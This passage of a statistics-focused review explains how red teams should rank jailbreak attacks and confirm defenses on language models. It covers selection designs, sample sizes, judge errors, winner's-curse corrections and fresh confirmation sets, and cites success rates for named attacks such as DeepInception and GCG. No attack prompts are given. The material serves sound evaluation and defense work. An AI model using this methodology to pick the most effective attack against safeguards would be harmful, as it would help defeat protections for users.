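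Both sides could be right about their own simulations, because the inflation depends on the number of votes. Four times as many votes would halve the standard error and reduce the inflation from 22 points to 11. Whatever its size, the advantage goes only to companies that test many variants. Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker one gets several tries. They recommend a public limit on the number of private variants and permanent publication of all the variants' scores.

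### Reasoning gains on thirty questions

Some of the clearest effects of small tests appear when language models are tested on mathematics. AIME'24, a popular test from a school competition, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this test and two others, changing only the random seed. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The larger figures are probably ranges, since 30 independent answers can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Either way, a single run could easily create or hide a gain of several points.

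Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested recently published models under the same conditions, focusing on small models that other teams had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Many scored well below their published results on AIME'24. The gains of models built on DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a popular base model, fell entirely within the range of the base model's own scores. Models trained on worked solutions held up better.

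The drops probably had causes besides luck. The original papers used different software, different amounts of randomness and anywhere from one to 64 responses per question. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature could change a score by up to 15. A team that tries several setups and reports the best result therefore has a wide range of scores to choose from.

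Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Averaging reduces the luck in the responses, but it can't make up for having only 30 questions. The models trained by reinforcement learning also did much worse on the following year's questions, AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which researchers improved their models' scores on one particular test.

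### Which errors change the order

ImageNet scores fell by more than 10 points without disturbing the ranking, while a change of 0.1 points was enough to rearrange its top four. The size of a drop therefore says little about whether an order will hold. It helps to split each score into four parts:

score = true value + shift shared by all + bias of this competitor + chance

A change in the test, such as harder images, doesn't alter the ranking if it affects all competitors similarly. Random error can alter the ranking when it is large compared with the true differences between competitors, but it shrinks as the test grows. A bias that favors one competitor can alter the ranking in a test of any size.

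Suppose attack A has a true ASR of 60% and attack B has one of 50%. If new requests are harder and lower both rates by 15 points, A still leads by 10 points. If each attack is tested on its own set of 100 requests, the measured gap has a standard error of 7 points, and A scores higher about 92% of the time. With 10,000 requests each, B would almost never score higher by chance.

If B's developers try 27 equally good versions, each on its own 100 requests, and publish the best result, B's expected score rises by 10 points, which erases A's lead. With 10,000 requests per version, the same selection adds only one point, so even heavy selection does little harm on a large enough test. This largely explains why the results of Kaggle's largest competitions held up so well.

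A larger test gives no such protection against a judge that favors B or against weak testing. The reported ranking of the image defenses was highly reliable, but the top of it was mostly wrong.

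## Choosing the best of ten attacks with a stated error rate

A larger test makes a ranking less likely to be due to luck, and a tester can calculate the size needed before running any attacks. Statisticians call this problem ranking and selection. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace it to farming and medicine in the 1950s, when researchers tested whether several grains gave the same yield or several drugs worked equally well. Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, wrote that "the experimenter's problems begin when he obtains a significant result". Such a result meant that the grains differed, but a farmer still didn't know which one to plant.

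### The smallest lead that matters

In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer showed how to design an experiment for choosing the best option. The tester decides in advance on the smallest lead worth detecting, δ, and the probability of picking the best attack whenever its lead is at least δ. Smaller leads fall in what Bechhofer called the indifference zone, where the tester doesn't mind which attack is picked.

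Without such a zone, no test with a fixed sample size could guarantee the stated error rate. If two attacks are exactly tied, each comes first half the time, and a true lead of a hundredth of a point barely changes that.

To find the sample size, Bechhofer took the hardest case outside the zone, in which the best attack leads by exactly δ and all the others are tied behind it. A rival further back would be less likely to overtake. Assume that each attack faces its own n requests, that every response is judged correctly, and that the outcome of a single response has standard deviation σ. The standard error of a score is then σ/√n, and the best attack's lead, measured in standard errors, is

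c = δ√n / σ

If the best attack's own score is off by x standard errors, one rival scores below it with probability Φ(x + c), and all nine do so with probability Φ(x + c)⁹. Averaging over x gives

P(correct choice) = ∫ Φ(x + c)⁹ φ(x) dx

The tester finds the c that makes this equal to the wanted probability and solves for the sample size:

n = (cσ/δ)²

For ten attacks and a probability of 95%, c is 3.42. The efficiency figures for 95% in *A Two-Stage Minimax Procedure with Screening for Selecting the Largest Normal Mean* (Tamhane and Bechhofer, 1978) imply this value, and the paper quotes 2.9829 for 90% from Bechhofer's original table.

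If an attack succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of a single success-or-failure result is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, identifying the best attack when it leads by 10 percentage points takes (3.42 × 0.5 / 0.10)², or 293 requests per attack and 2,930 for all ten. A 5-point lead takes about 1,170 requests per attack, because halving the lead quadruples the required sample.

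Run the other way, the same integral shows what a smaller test can do.

| Requests per attack | Chance of picking the best, 10-point lead | Chance of picking the best, 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 25% |
| 100 | 67% | 34% |
| 293 | 95% | 58% |
| 1,170 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Choosing one of ten attacks at random would identify the best one 10% of the time. Testing each attack on 50 requests improves those odds, but even when the best attack has a 10-point lead, the choice is wrong slightly more often than it is right.

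A wrong choice matters less when the best attack's lead is small. Hong and colleagues describe an alternative measure, the expected opportunity cost, which weights each mistake by the performance lost. With 100 requests per attack, the tester loses an average of 3.3 points of true ASR whether the best attack leads by 10 points or by 5. Mistakes are twice as common with the 5-point lead, but each loses half as many points.

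Several attacks will often be within δ of the best. Bechhofer's design has a 95% chance of choosing the best attack or one of these, which is enough for a tester who does not care about differences smaller than δ. Hong and colleagues warn that some other indifference-zone procedures do not guarantee this.

The margin also has to be chosen independently of the results it will be used to test. A tester who sees a 6-point gap and then claims that 5 points was always the smallest lead that mattered has fitted the margin to the result. Neuhof and Benjamini advise setting the margin from knowledge of the field or, if it must come from the scores, setting it on one part of the data and testing on another.

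### A group instead of a single name

Shanti Gupta took a different approach in 1956. His rule returns a group of attacks that contains the best one with a stated probability, whatever the true ASRs are. It keeps every attack whose score is within

d × σ/√n

of the top score. The constant d solves the same integral as Bechhofer's c, so for ten attacks and 95% it is again 3.42. With 100 requests per attack and a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule keeps everything within 17 points of the leader.

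Gupta's rule needs no indifference zone, because an uninformative test returns a large group. If all ten attacks are equally good, the group has 9.5 members on average, which Gupta and Panchapakesan give as the maximum. If one attack leads nine equal rivals by 10 points, the expected size is 8.4 with 100 requests per attack, 5.5 with 293 and 1.1 with 1,170. The group is still large at 293 requests, even though the top scorer is then the right choice 95% of the time, because Bechhofer's 95% guarantee assumes a lead of at least 10 points and Gupta's rule must also cover smaller leads.

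For Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen3 scores, with eight attacks and 50 requests, the constant is 3.31. Using the largest possible standard error for every attack gives a margin of 23 points, so the group is DeepInception (50%), AutoDAN (46%), PAP (36%) and GCG (28%). The beta-binomial model gave a much stronger conclusion, a 96% chance that the best attack was one of the first two, because it assumed a particular spread of true ASRs, whereas Gupta's rule has to work for any spread.

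A safety team testing a model before release should usually prefer the group. Running three unnecessary attacks uses some computing time, while leaving out the strongest one could mean releasing a model with a weakness nobody measured. Someone who can use only one attack, perhaps because each run is expensive or because a paper needs a single baseline, should say how likely that attack is to be the strongest.

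"Best" can also mean the attack that wins most often rather than the one with the highest average. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) looks for a group that contains the algorithm most likely to win on a future dataset, a problem it traces to a 1967 paper by Gupta and Nagel. The two definitions can lead to different choices. If attack A beats attack B by 2 points on seven kinds of harm and loses by 30 points on the other three, A wins most categories, but its average is 7.6 points lower.

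### Dropping weak attacks early

Bechhofer's design gives a hopeless attack as many requests as a promising one. Tamhane and Bechhofer fixed this by splitting the test into two stages. Their worked example has ten candidates and requires a 90% probability of choosing the best one when it leads by at least one-fifth of a standard deviation. For attacks with a standard deviation of 0.5, that is a lead of 10 percentage points. The single-stage design needs 223 requests per attack to meet this requirement.

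In their version, the tester first gives every attack 107 requests. The tester then drops any attack more than 6.5 points behind the leader, gives each remaining attack another 158 requests, and picks the one with the highest score over both stages.

The single-stage design always takes 2,230 responses. The two-stage design averages 1,775 if all the attacks are equal, 1,510 if one leads the rest by 10 points, and 1,070 if the leader is so far ahead that the first stage always eliminates the others. It can take as many as 2,650 if the first stage eliminates no attacks. At 95%, the two-stage design cuts the average for a 10-point lead from about 2,930 responses to 1,910.

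Edward Paulson's 1964 procedure checks after every request instead of once. It drops an attack as soon as some surviving rival is ahead of it by at least a − λn successes, where

a = ln((k − 1)/α) × σ² / (δ − λ)

and k is the number of attacks, α the allowed error rate and λ a number between 0 and δ. With ten attacks, an error rate of 5%, a 10-point margin and λ = 0.05, a comes to 26. An attack therefore goes out if it is 21 successes behind after 100 requests, or 11 behind after 300. An attack that is truly 10 points worse than the best will typically last about 170 requests. The allowance reaches zero after 520, so the test cannot go on forever.

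Checking results continually can take more observations than fixing the sample size in advance. Tamhane and Bechhofer compare their two-stage plan with an older sequential procedure that drops no candidates and stops when one is far enough ahead. In their example, the sequential procedure averages 1,453 observations when the best candidate leads by the margin, slightly fewer than the two-stage plan. When all ten candidates are equal, it averages 2,906, more than the single-stage design, with a standard deviation of about 1,745. A team with a fixed budget might run out of money before the procedure stopped.

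Machine-learning researchers call the same problem best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with several levers. A gambler wants to win money while learning which lever pays best, but in best-arm identification only the final choice counts. According to Hong and colleagues, best-arm methods usually assume that outcomes are bounded or have suitably thin tails, whereas ranking and selection assumes a bell curve. The best-arm assumption suits attacks better, because each attempt either succeeds or fails and its outcome is therefore bounded.

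A common method puts a confidence interval around each candidate's score and drops a candidate once its interval lies wholly below another's. *Extreme Population Selection under Multistage Sampling design With Applications* (2026) proves that a procedure of this kind finds the best candidate with at least the stated probability, in the limit of very small differences. The procedure divides the allowed error among the candidates so that the guarantee covers all of them. For ten attacks at 95%, each interval extends 2.8 standard errors on each side of the score, and the intervals of two attacks that score 10 points apart stop overlapping only after about 790 requests per attack. Paulson's rule needs fewer requests because it compares two scores directly and ignores leads smaller than the margin.

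### One thousand responses

Indifference-zone methods fix the error rate and let the number of runs vary. As *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) points out, that number has no upper limit. Most red teams, however, start with a fixed budget.

Successive halving is a simple way to spend it. The tester splits the budget equally between rounds, divides each round's share equally among the surviving attacks, and drops the worse half after each round. With ten attacks and about 1,000 responses, the schedule might look like this:

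| Round | Attacks left | New requests per attack | Kept | Chance that the best attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 82% |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 3 | 93% |
| 3 | 3 | 83 | 2 | 97% |
| 4 | 2 | 125 | 1 | 94% |

These chances assume that the best attack leads nine equal rivals by 10 points and that each round is judged only on its new requests. Their product is a 70% chance of picking the best attack, compared with 67% when every attack is tested on 100 requests. Pooling the results from all rounds would raise the 70%, but not above 82%, because the first round eliminates the best attack 18% of the time.

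The gain is small because nine attacks are tied. Halving saves effort by dropping clearly weak attacks, and here there are none. If the best attack instead succeeded 50% of the time, a close rival 45% and the other eight 30%, equal allocation would pick the best 76% of the time, keeping the standard deviation at 0.5 for simplicity. With halving and pooled scores, the two strong attacks would usually both reach the last round, with 283 requests each, and the best would win roughly 85% of the time overall. The first round would still be the weak point, since it would eliminate the best attack about 4% of the time.

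Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in 1996, asks how the budget should be divided if the true ASRs were known. A rival's share is proportional to

(σ / gap)²

where the gap is its distance from the best attack. When all the standard deviations are equal, the best attack's own share is the square root of the sum of the squares of the others' shares. In the example, the close rival is 5 points behind and the others 20, so it gets 16 times as many requests as each of them. Out of 3,000 responses, the two leaders get about 1,200 each and the rest about 75. The chance of a correct choice rises to 99%, compared with 89% for equal allocation.

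With only 1,000 responses the advantage disappears, and both ways of dividing the budget succeed about 76% of the time. The formula is derived for large budgets. On this small one, it gives each of the eight weak attacks 25 requests, so one of them is fairly likely to come first by luck. Halving also starts with 25 requests per attack, but it tests a lucky attack again.

The true ASRs are not known in advance, so practical versions start with a few requests for every attack, estimate the gaps, and recalculate the shares as results come in. Hong and colleagues note that such fixed-budget methods do not guarantee any particular probability of choosing correctly, only that they would find the best attack if the budget grew without limit.

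### Why an adaptive test spoils its own scores

Methods that drop attacks early are good at finding the best attack but estimate ASRs poorly. Suppose an attack has a true ASR of 50% and its first score is equally likely to be 45% or 55%. If it scores 45%, the tester drops it, and 45% is its final score. If it scores 55%, the tester runs the same number of new requests, which average 50%, so the pooled score averages 52.5%. The expected final score is therefore 48.75%, which is below the true ASR even though every response was judged correctly.

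In the final table, the dropped attacks look 5 points worse than they are, because they were dropped after bad luck and not tested again. The survivors look 2.5 points better than they are. Together, these biases exaggerate the difference between attacks that may be equally good.

The effect is larger in the halving schedule because 25 requests per attack give a standard error of 10 points. If all ten attacks have a true ASR of 50%, the measured ASRs average 57.4% for the five that survive the first round and 42.6% for the five eliminated. Adding another 50 requests per survivor reduces the survivors' average excess to 2.5 points, but the second cut again favors attacks that scored high by chance.

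Scoring attacks only on the new requests in the last round removes the luck carried over from earlier rounds. The winner's score is still biased because those requests were used to choose the winner, so the published ASR has to come from requests that weren't. Publishing the whole table with the number of requests beside each score would at least let readers see that the losers' scores are the least reliable.

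In adaptive tests, differences in request difficulty can also look like differences between attacks. If the first 25 requests happen to be easy, the attacks dropped after round one keep inflated scores, while the remaining attacks go on to harder requests. Comparing the remaining attacks with each other is still fair if they all get the same new requests in each round.

### Shared requests and rates near zero

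Bechhofer's sample sizes are for attacks tested on separate requests. Testing all the attacks on the same requests reduces the number needed. Hong and colleagues say that simulation researchers likewise need smaller samples when they expose all their candidates to the same random conditions. If the errors of any two attacks have a correlation of ρ, the required number of requests is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the 293 requests for a 10-point lead fall to 147, and 100 shared requests give an 88% chance of picking the best attack, compared with 67% for 100 separate requests. At 0.06, the lowest correlation implied by the fits of Feng and colleagues, 275 requests are still needed. A cautious tester would therefore plan for separate requests.

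The standard deviation of 0.5 is also cautious, since it is exact only for an attack that succeeds half the time. At an ASR of 10% the standard deviation is 0.3, and detecting the same lead in points takes 36% as many requests. Yosef Rinott's 1978 extension of Bechhofer's design estimates each candidate's standard deviation in a pilot stage and gives the noisier ones more observations. This can go wrong when successes are rare. If the defense blocks every attempt an attack makes in the pilot, that attack's estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns no further tests to the candidate that most needs them.

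When success rates are near zero, the differences that matter are also smaller. A defense that lets through 2% of harmful requests is twice as good as one that lets through 4%, but the gap is only 2 percentage points. If the best of ten defenses lets through 2% and the other nine let through 4%, a tester needs about 850 requests per defense to have a 95% chance of identifying the best one. With 50 requests each, the best defense has a 36% chance of blocking all 50, and there is a 71% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. Bechhofer's constant relies on a normal approximation, which is poor with so few successes, so the tester should calculate the chance of a correct choice directly from the binomial distribution.

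The same arithmetic applies to attacks with success rates near 100%. A tester can separate ten such attacks with thousands of requests, but using harder requests, or allowing fewer attempts per request, might separate them with much less testing. Either change alters what is being estimated, so the tester needs a reason to care about the harder version of the test.

### One best attack or several that differ

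All these methods are meant to find the attack with the highest ASR, but a safety team may learn more from a different one. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, B on 55 and C on 30. If A also succeeds on 50 of the 55 requests where B succeeds, but on only five of the 30 where C does, then adding B to A reveals five more failures and adding C reveals 25, even though C has the lowest ASR.

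In the published scores on Qwen3, DeepInception succeeded on 25 of the 50 requests and AutoDAN on 23. Together they could have succeeded on anywhere from 25 to 48 requests, depending on how many successes overlapped. A ranking doesn't show this overlap, so a team needs the results for each request to know whether running both attacks is worthwhile.

One way to build a set is to start with the attack that succeeds on the most requests, then keep adding whichever attack succeeds on the most of those that remain. As with the PAIR configurations that Maple and colleagues combined, each added attack should reveal more new failures than another run of an attack already in the set. If a second run of A would reveal ten new failures, C's real contribution is closer to 15 than 25, and B adds less than that second run would.

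The winner's curse also applies when choosing a set of attacks. After attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, 40 remain. If each of the other nine attacks has a 5% chance of succeeding on each remaining request, each would add two successes on average, but the best of the nine will appear to add about four. Later additions are compared on fewer remaining requests, so their order depends more on luck. A team that searches all 45 pairs and 120 trios for the best set is also choosing the highest of many more than ten scores.

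Attacks can also complement each other by being strong on different kinds of harm. Neuhof and Benjamini found that language models formed several distinct groups on questions about clinical knowledge, but were almost indistinguishable on virology. They suggest that subjects with large differences can help in choosing a model for a new subject. A red team could likewise choose an attack for each kind of harm, but splitting 100 requests among ten kinds leaves ten for each choice. Even if the best attack led the other nine by 30 points, a red team using ten requests per attack would identify it only about 65% of the time.

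## Choosing on one set of requests and confirming on another

After choosing an attack, a team still has to report how well it works, and the score that put the attack first is probably too high. How to correct the score depends on what it will be used for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three quantities for companies that test several versions of something and adopt the best performer.

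Suppose attack A has a true ASR of 60% and attack B has one of 55%, but B scores 64% and wins. B's score is 9 points above its own true ASR, an error that Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse. It is 4 points above the true ASR of the best attack, which they call the global winner's curse. The team also loses 5 points of true ASR by using B instead of A, and this loss is its regret. The three are always related by

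selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

The 9 points matter to anyone who wants to predict B's next score. The 4 matter to a developer who wants to know how vulnerable its model is to the best of these attacks, and the 5 matter to a team deciding which attack to use. Regret is never negative, so no correction can remove both kinds of curse on average unless the team always picks the best attack. Correcting B's score after the choice doesn't reduce the regret either, because the team is still using B.

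Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulations with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. When the options were equally good or close, cross-fitting left the least selective bias. This method picks a winner on each half of the data, scores it on the other half and averages the two scores. If the halves pick different attacks, the average describes neither. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected score did best. For attacks that succeed about half the time, that lead would be about 40 percentage points, which is rare among the leaders of a ranking.

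### Intervals from the scores that picked the winner

A team with no fresh data can still calculate an interval that accounts for how the winner was chosen. The simplest way is to widen the intervals for all the attacks until they all contain their true values at once 95% of the time. The winner's interval is then valid whichever attack wins. For ten attacks, it extends 2.8 standard errors on each side of the score instead of the usual 1.96.

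Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, developed two alternatives. Their conditional method uses the fact that the winner must have scored above the runner-up. Let x be the winner's score, r the runner-up's, s the standard error and μ a possible true ASR for the winner. If the attacks' errors are independent, the chance that a winning score would be at least x is

[1 − Φ((x − μ)/s)] / [1 − Φ((r − μ)/s)]

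The 95% interval contains every μ for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The μ that makes it 50% is an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low. The guarantee holds separately for each attack that might win, which is more than most teams need. The hybrid method guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all possible winners. It starts with a simple 99.5% interval and applies the conditional calculation only to values inside it.

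The table shows 95% intervals for an attack that scored 60% in a comparison of ten attacks, each tested on 100 separate requests. Eight of the other attacks scored 40%, and the runner-up's score varies.

| Runner-up's score | Ordinary interval | Conditional | Hybrid | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 50–70% | 0–67% | 43–68% | 46–74% |
| 55% | 50–70% | 40–70% | 44–70% | 46–74% |
| 45% | 50–70% | 50–70% | 50–70% | 46–74% |

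With a clear winner, the conditional and hybrid intervals are almost the same as the ordinary one. In a near tie, the conditional interval is useless, because a score just above the cutoff is compatible with almost any low true ASR. The conditional method's central estimate for the winner is 44%, well below the runner-up's raw score. The hybrid interval is much narrower. Unlike the simultaneous interval, it also extends further down than up, which is appropriate because a winner's score is likely to be too high.

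Andrews and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated how much moving to the most promising neighborhoods in 50 US regions would raise children's later incomes. The ordinary intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, the hybrid intervals 3.58 and the conditional intervals 21.46. The hybrid method lowered the average estimated gain from 12.25 points to 10.27.

Their other case shows that a disappointing re-test may have little to do with luck. JOBSTART, a job-training trial, found large gains in earnings at only one of its 13 sites, San Jose. When other sites copied San Jose's program, participants earned slightly less than the comparison group. The winner's curse was a plausible explanation, because in simulations based on the trial, an ordinary 95% interval for the winning site contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead that correcting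 for selection changed its estimate by at most $3, and the later result still fell outside the corrected forecast ranges. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the trial's standard errors, but the conclusion would change only if the true ones were about 1.7 times larger.

Zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian (2024) introduced in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, narrows the simultaneous interval by giving less weight to candidates that had little chance of winning. If there are no such candidates, it gives the ordinary simultaneous interval, and if one candidate is far ahead, the interval is close to an uncorrected one. Unlike the hybrid method, it also works when the correlations between the candidates' errors are unknown, as with a published table of attacks tested on the same requests.

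The zoom correction can discount an attack that trails the leader by enough, and the gap required is smaller in larger tests. With ten attacks and 100 requests each, an attack has to trail by about 56 points before the lower side of the interval narrows, so the correction would change nothing in the table above. With 1,000 requests each, 18 points are enough. If the leader then has one close rival and the other eight attacks trail by 30 points, the interval extends 3.5 points each way instead of 4.4. An uncorrected interval would extend 3.1 points.

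Zrnic and Fithian also used the correction to list the models that could truly be best on Chatbot Arena. At 90% confidence, it reduced the list from nine models to six for win rates and from two to one for scores that account for opponents' strength.

Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, explain why widening an interval around the winner's raw score is inefficient. The interval is centered too high, so it has to be wide enough to make up for that bias as well as for chance. In their simulations of the winner's curse, even the narrowest valid interval of this type was wider on average than one that accounted for the selection directly.

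### What splitting the data costs

Fresh requests avoid the problem, because a winner's luck on the old requests has no effect on its score on the new ones. The ordinary interval around the new score is valid. If the team has to take the fresh requests out of a fixed supply, however, it has fewer left for choosing. With two attacks, the expected regret is

gap × Φ(−gap / (σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests used to choose and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. For a 10-point gap and 100 separate requests per attack, this is 0.8 points. If the team uses only 50 per attack to choose, it is 1.6 points. With ten attacks, one of which leads nine equal rivals by 10 points, the loss rises from 3.3 points to 5.2. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing a site on half the data reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than a quarter.

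Fifty requests also give a wider interval, about 28 points, compared with 20 to 26 points for the hybrid intervals in the table, which use all 100.

Splitting still has an advantage over any correction formula, because it also removes the luck from selection that was never reported, as long as nobody used the confirmation requests for tuning. The hybrid and zoom corrections account for the choice among the attacks in the table, but not for the 30 versions of one attack that its developers tried beforehand and never reported. An outside reader therefore has more reason to trust a confirmation score than a corrected one.

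### A full test of twelve attacks

Suppose a team wants to compare twelve attacks on one model. Before running anything, it writes down the protocol: what counts as a success, where the requests come from, how many attempts each attack gets, the exact model version and settings, and what happens to empty or broken responses. It also writes down the rule for dropping attacks, which comparison it will treat as the main result, and how many fresh requests it will use.

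The team then divides its requests at random into a selection set of 100 and a larger confirmation set, with the same mix of harms in each. Two wordings of the same request should go into the same set, or the confirmation set will repeat some requests already used for selection. Public collections are a poor source for the confirmation set because the attacks' developers may have tuned their methods on those requests.

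The protocol should also name two judges. Many attacks use a judge while they run, to choose which response to keep or when to stop. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this judge from the one that scores the final result, although in practice both may be the same model. Using the same model for both inflates the ASR, because an attack that stops when its judge labels a response a success will often stop on a false positive, which the same model then counts as a success in the final result.

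Suppose each response has a 2% chance of being a real success, and the judge passes every success but also 5% of failures. An attack with 20 attempts per request will get a response past this judge on 76% of requests, but only 29% of those responses are real successes, so the true ASR is 22%. Rescoring those responses with a second judge that has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes would give an ASR of 25%. Two similar language models probably share many mistakes, so the second judge should be of a different kind, and people should check a sample of its verdicts for each attack.

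The team now runs all twelve attacks on the same 100 requests. Suppose A to E score 62%, 58%, 55%, 51% and 47%, and the other seven score 41% or less. Under the cautious assumption that the errors are unrelated, Gupta's rule keeps every attack within about 17 points of the leader, so A to E advance. The team names A as its main attack. It also adds a baseline in which each unmodified request is sent as many times as each attack is allowed to try.

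### How many fresh requests are enough

Because the attacks share requests, the team can compare A and B request by request. Each request counts as +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the difference δ between the two ASRs. If the attacks disagree on a share ψ of the requests, the variance of a single number is ψ − δ². To detect a difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

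n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

For a 10-point difference and disagreement on 30% of requests, this is 7.85 × 0.29 / 0.01, or about 230 requests. The team needs 110 if the attacks disagree on 15% of requests and about 385 if they disagree on half. A 5-point difference with 30% disagreement requires about 930.

The selection set gives a rough estimate of ψ, but the team shouldn't take δ from it, because A's lead there is probably inflated. If A led by 10 points and its true lead is 5, a test with 230 requests has only a 28% chance of detecting the true lead. The team should instead set δ to the smallest difference that would matter to it. To compare A with all four rivals and the baseline while keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the team needs about 340 requests for a 10-point difference.

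Suppose the team uses 240 fresh requests, with these results:

| Attack | Selection set | Confirmation set | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 56% | 50–62% |
| B | 58% | 57% | 51–63% |
| C | 55% | 49% | 43–55% |
| D | 51% | 52% | 46–58% |
| E | 47% | 43% | 37–49% |
| Unmodified requests | – | 27% | 21–33% |

The team should report that A has an ASR of 56%. It can also publish the selection scores, but not as the result. If A alone succeeded on 34 requests and B alone on 37, the difference between their ASRs is −1 point, with an interval from −8 to 6, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method. Comparing A with the unmodified requests gives a much more useful finding than A's first place. If A alone succeeded on 85 requests and the unmodified requests alone on 16, A's ASR is 29 points higher than the baseline, with an interval from 21 to 36.

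Announcing B as the winner because it has the highest confirmation score would be a mistake, since choosing the best of five scores brings back the winner's curse. With five equally good attacks, the top score would be too high by almost 4 points on average if each attack were tested on separate requests, and by somewhat less if they all shared the same requests. A team that wants to make claims about all five should use simultaneous intervals, which extend about 8 points either side of each score instead of 6.

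### Combining the two sets of scores

Discarding the selection scores wastes data, but pooling them with the confirmation scores brings back some of the bias. *Two stage conditionally unbiased estimators of the selected mean* (Cohen and Sackrowitz, 1989) proves that for normal or yes-or-no data, no estimate from a single test can be unbiased for every candidate that might win. A second test of the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible, and the paper derives the one with the lowest variance for normal data.

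The estimate starts from the fresh score, which is unbiased but ignores the selection data. It then averages the fresh score over all the ways in which the two tests could have given the same pooled score with the same attack still winning. The averaging removes noise without adding bias. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the winner's selection and confirmation scores, the result is

estimate = pooled score − s₂² / √(s₁² + s₂²) × φ(w)/Φ(w)

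w = (pooled score − runner-up's selection score) × √(s₁² + s₂²) / s₁²

If only A had gone forward, and each attack had been tested on its own set of requests, A's pooled score over 340 requests would be 57.6%. With B's selection score at 58%, the correction is 1.5 points, which lowers the estimate to 56.2%, close to the fresh score of 55.8%. If B, the runner-up, had scored only 45%, the correction would be almost zero, because A's win would have depended very little on luck.

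An unbiased estimate isn't always the most accurate one, though. Masihuddin and Misra (2023), in *On Estimating the Selected Treatment Mean under a Two-Stage Adaptive Design*, show that with two candidates, selection doesn't change the pooled score's expected squared error. Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean*, simulated six equally good treatments with equal noise in both stages. The typical error was 1.27 standard errors for the unbiased estimate, 1.23 for the pooled one, and between 0.65 and 0.92 for shrinkage estimates. But when one treatment was much better than the rest, some shrinkage estimates did worse than the pooled score.

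The formula also depends on how the team chose. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping* notes that the 1989 estimate is biased if the study can end after the first stage, for example when a team confirms an attack only if its first score was high enough. Robertson and Glimm (2018), in *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances*, allow several candidates to advance to the second stage. *Unbiased estimation in two-stage adaptive enrichment designs* (2026) covers a broad class of selection rules, though only for two stages. Sanchez (1989), in *Unbiased Estimation Following Selection for Bernoulli Populations*, gives a method for yes-or-no results. For a team whose attacks share requests, reporting the fresh scores alone is simpler, and with 240 fresh requests against 100 old ones it loses little precision.

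### Confirming a defense

For a defense, the best possible confirmation is a test with no successful attacks, but this doesn't mean that the true ASR is zero. If the true ASR is p, the chance of no successes on n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 fresh requests, the bound is 0.99%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests. If the team had instead tested ten defenses on the same 300 requests and picked one with no successes, the bound would be 1.75% after accounting for that choice.

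The bound depends on the number of requests, not the number of responses. Five attacks tried on 60 requests also produce 300 responses, but if none succeeds, the bound on the share of requests that at least one of the five attacks can break is 4.9%.

A judge that misses successful attacks makes the bound too low. If the judge recognizes 87% of them, correcting for the misses raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.14%. Gao's Qwen2.5-7B judge recognized only 17%, which would raise the bound to 5.7%. The bound also holds only for the number of attempts in the test, and an attacker who can keep trying will succeed more often.

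Most importantly, the bound applies only to the attacks in the test. AutoAttack nearly halved the robust accuracy of the image-classifier defense with the best published score, and running the developers' own attacks on more images could not have revealed this. A team confirming a defense should include attacks designed against it and describe the result as a bound for the attacks tested.

### Official guidance and laboratory practice

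In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. They found that organizations use different protocols, attempt limits and judges, and that no broad safety protocol had been applied consistently to the leading models. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

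According to Ulurmak and Kurban, the European Union's AI Act and assurance guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, both give developers reason to produce evaluation evidence that others can interpret. That aim is much more general than confirming a winner on fresh requests. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework helps testers analyze uncertain scores but doesn't require them to set requests aside.

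Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as authoritative on the protocol a developer says it used, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and keeping the model version constant. Both belong in the written protocol for the twelve attacks. Their main recommendations do not include a separate confirmation set.

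### When a confirmation set is hard to justify

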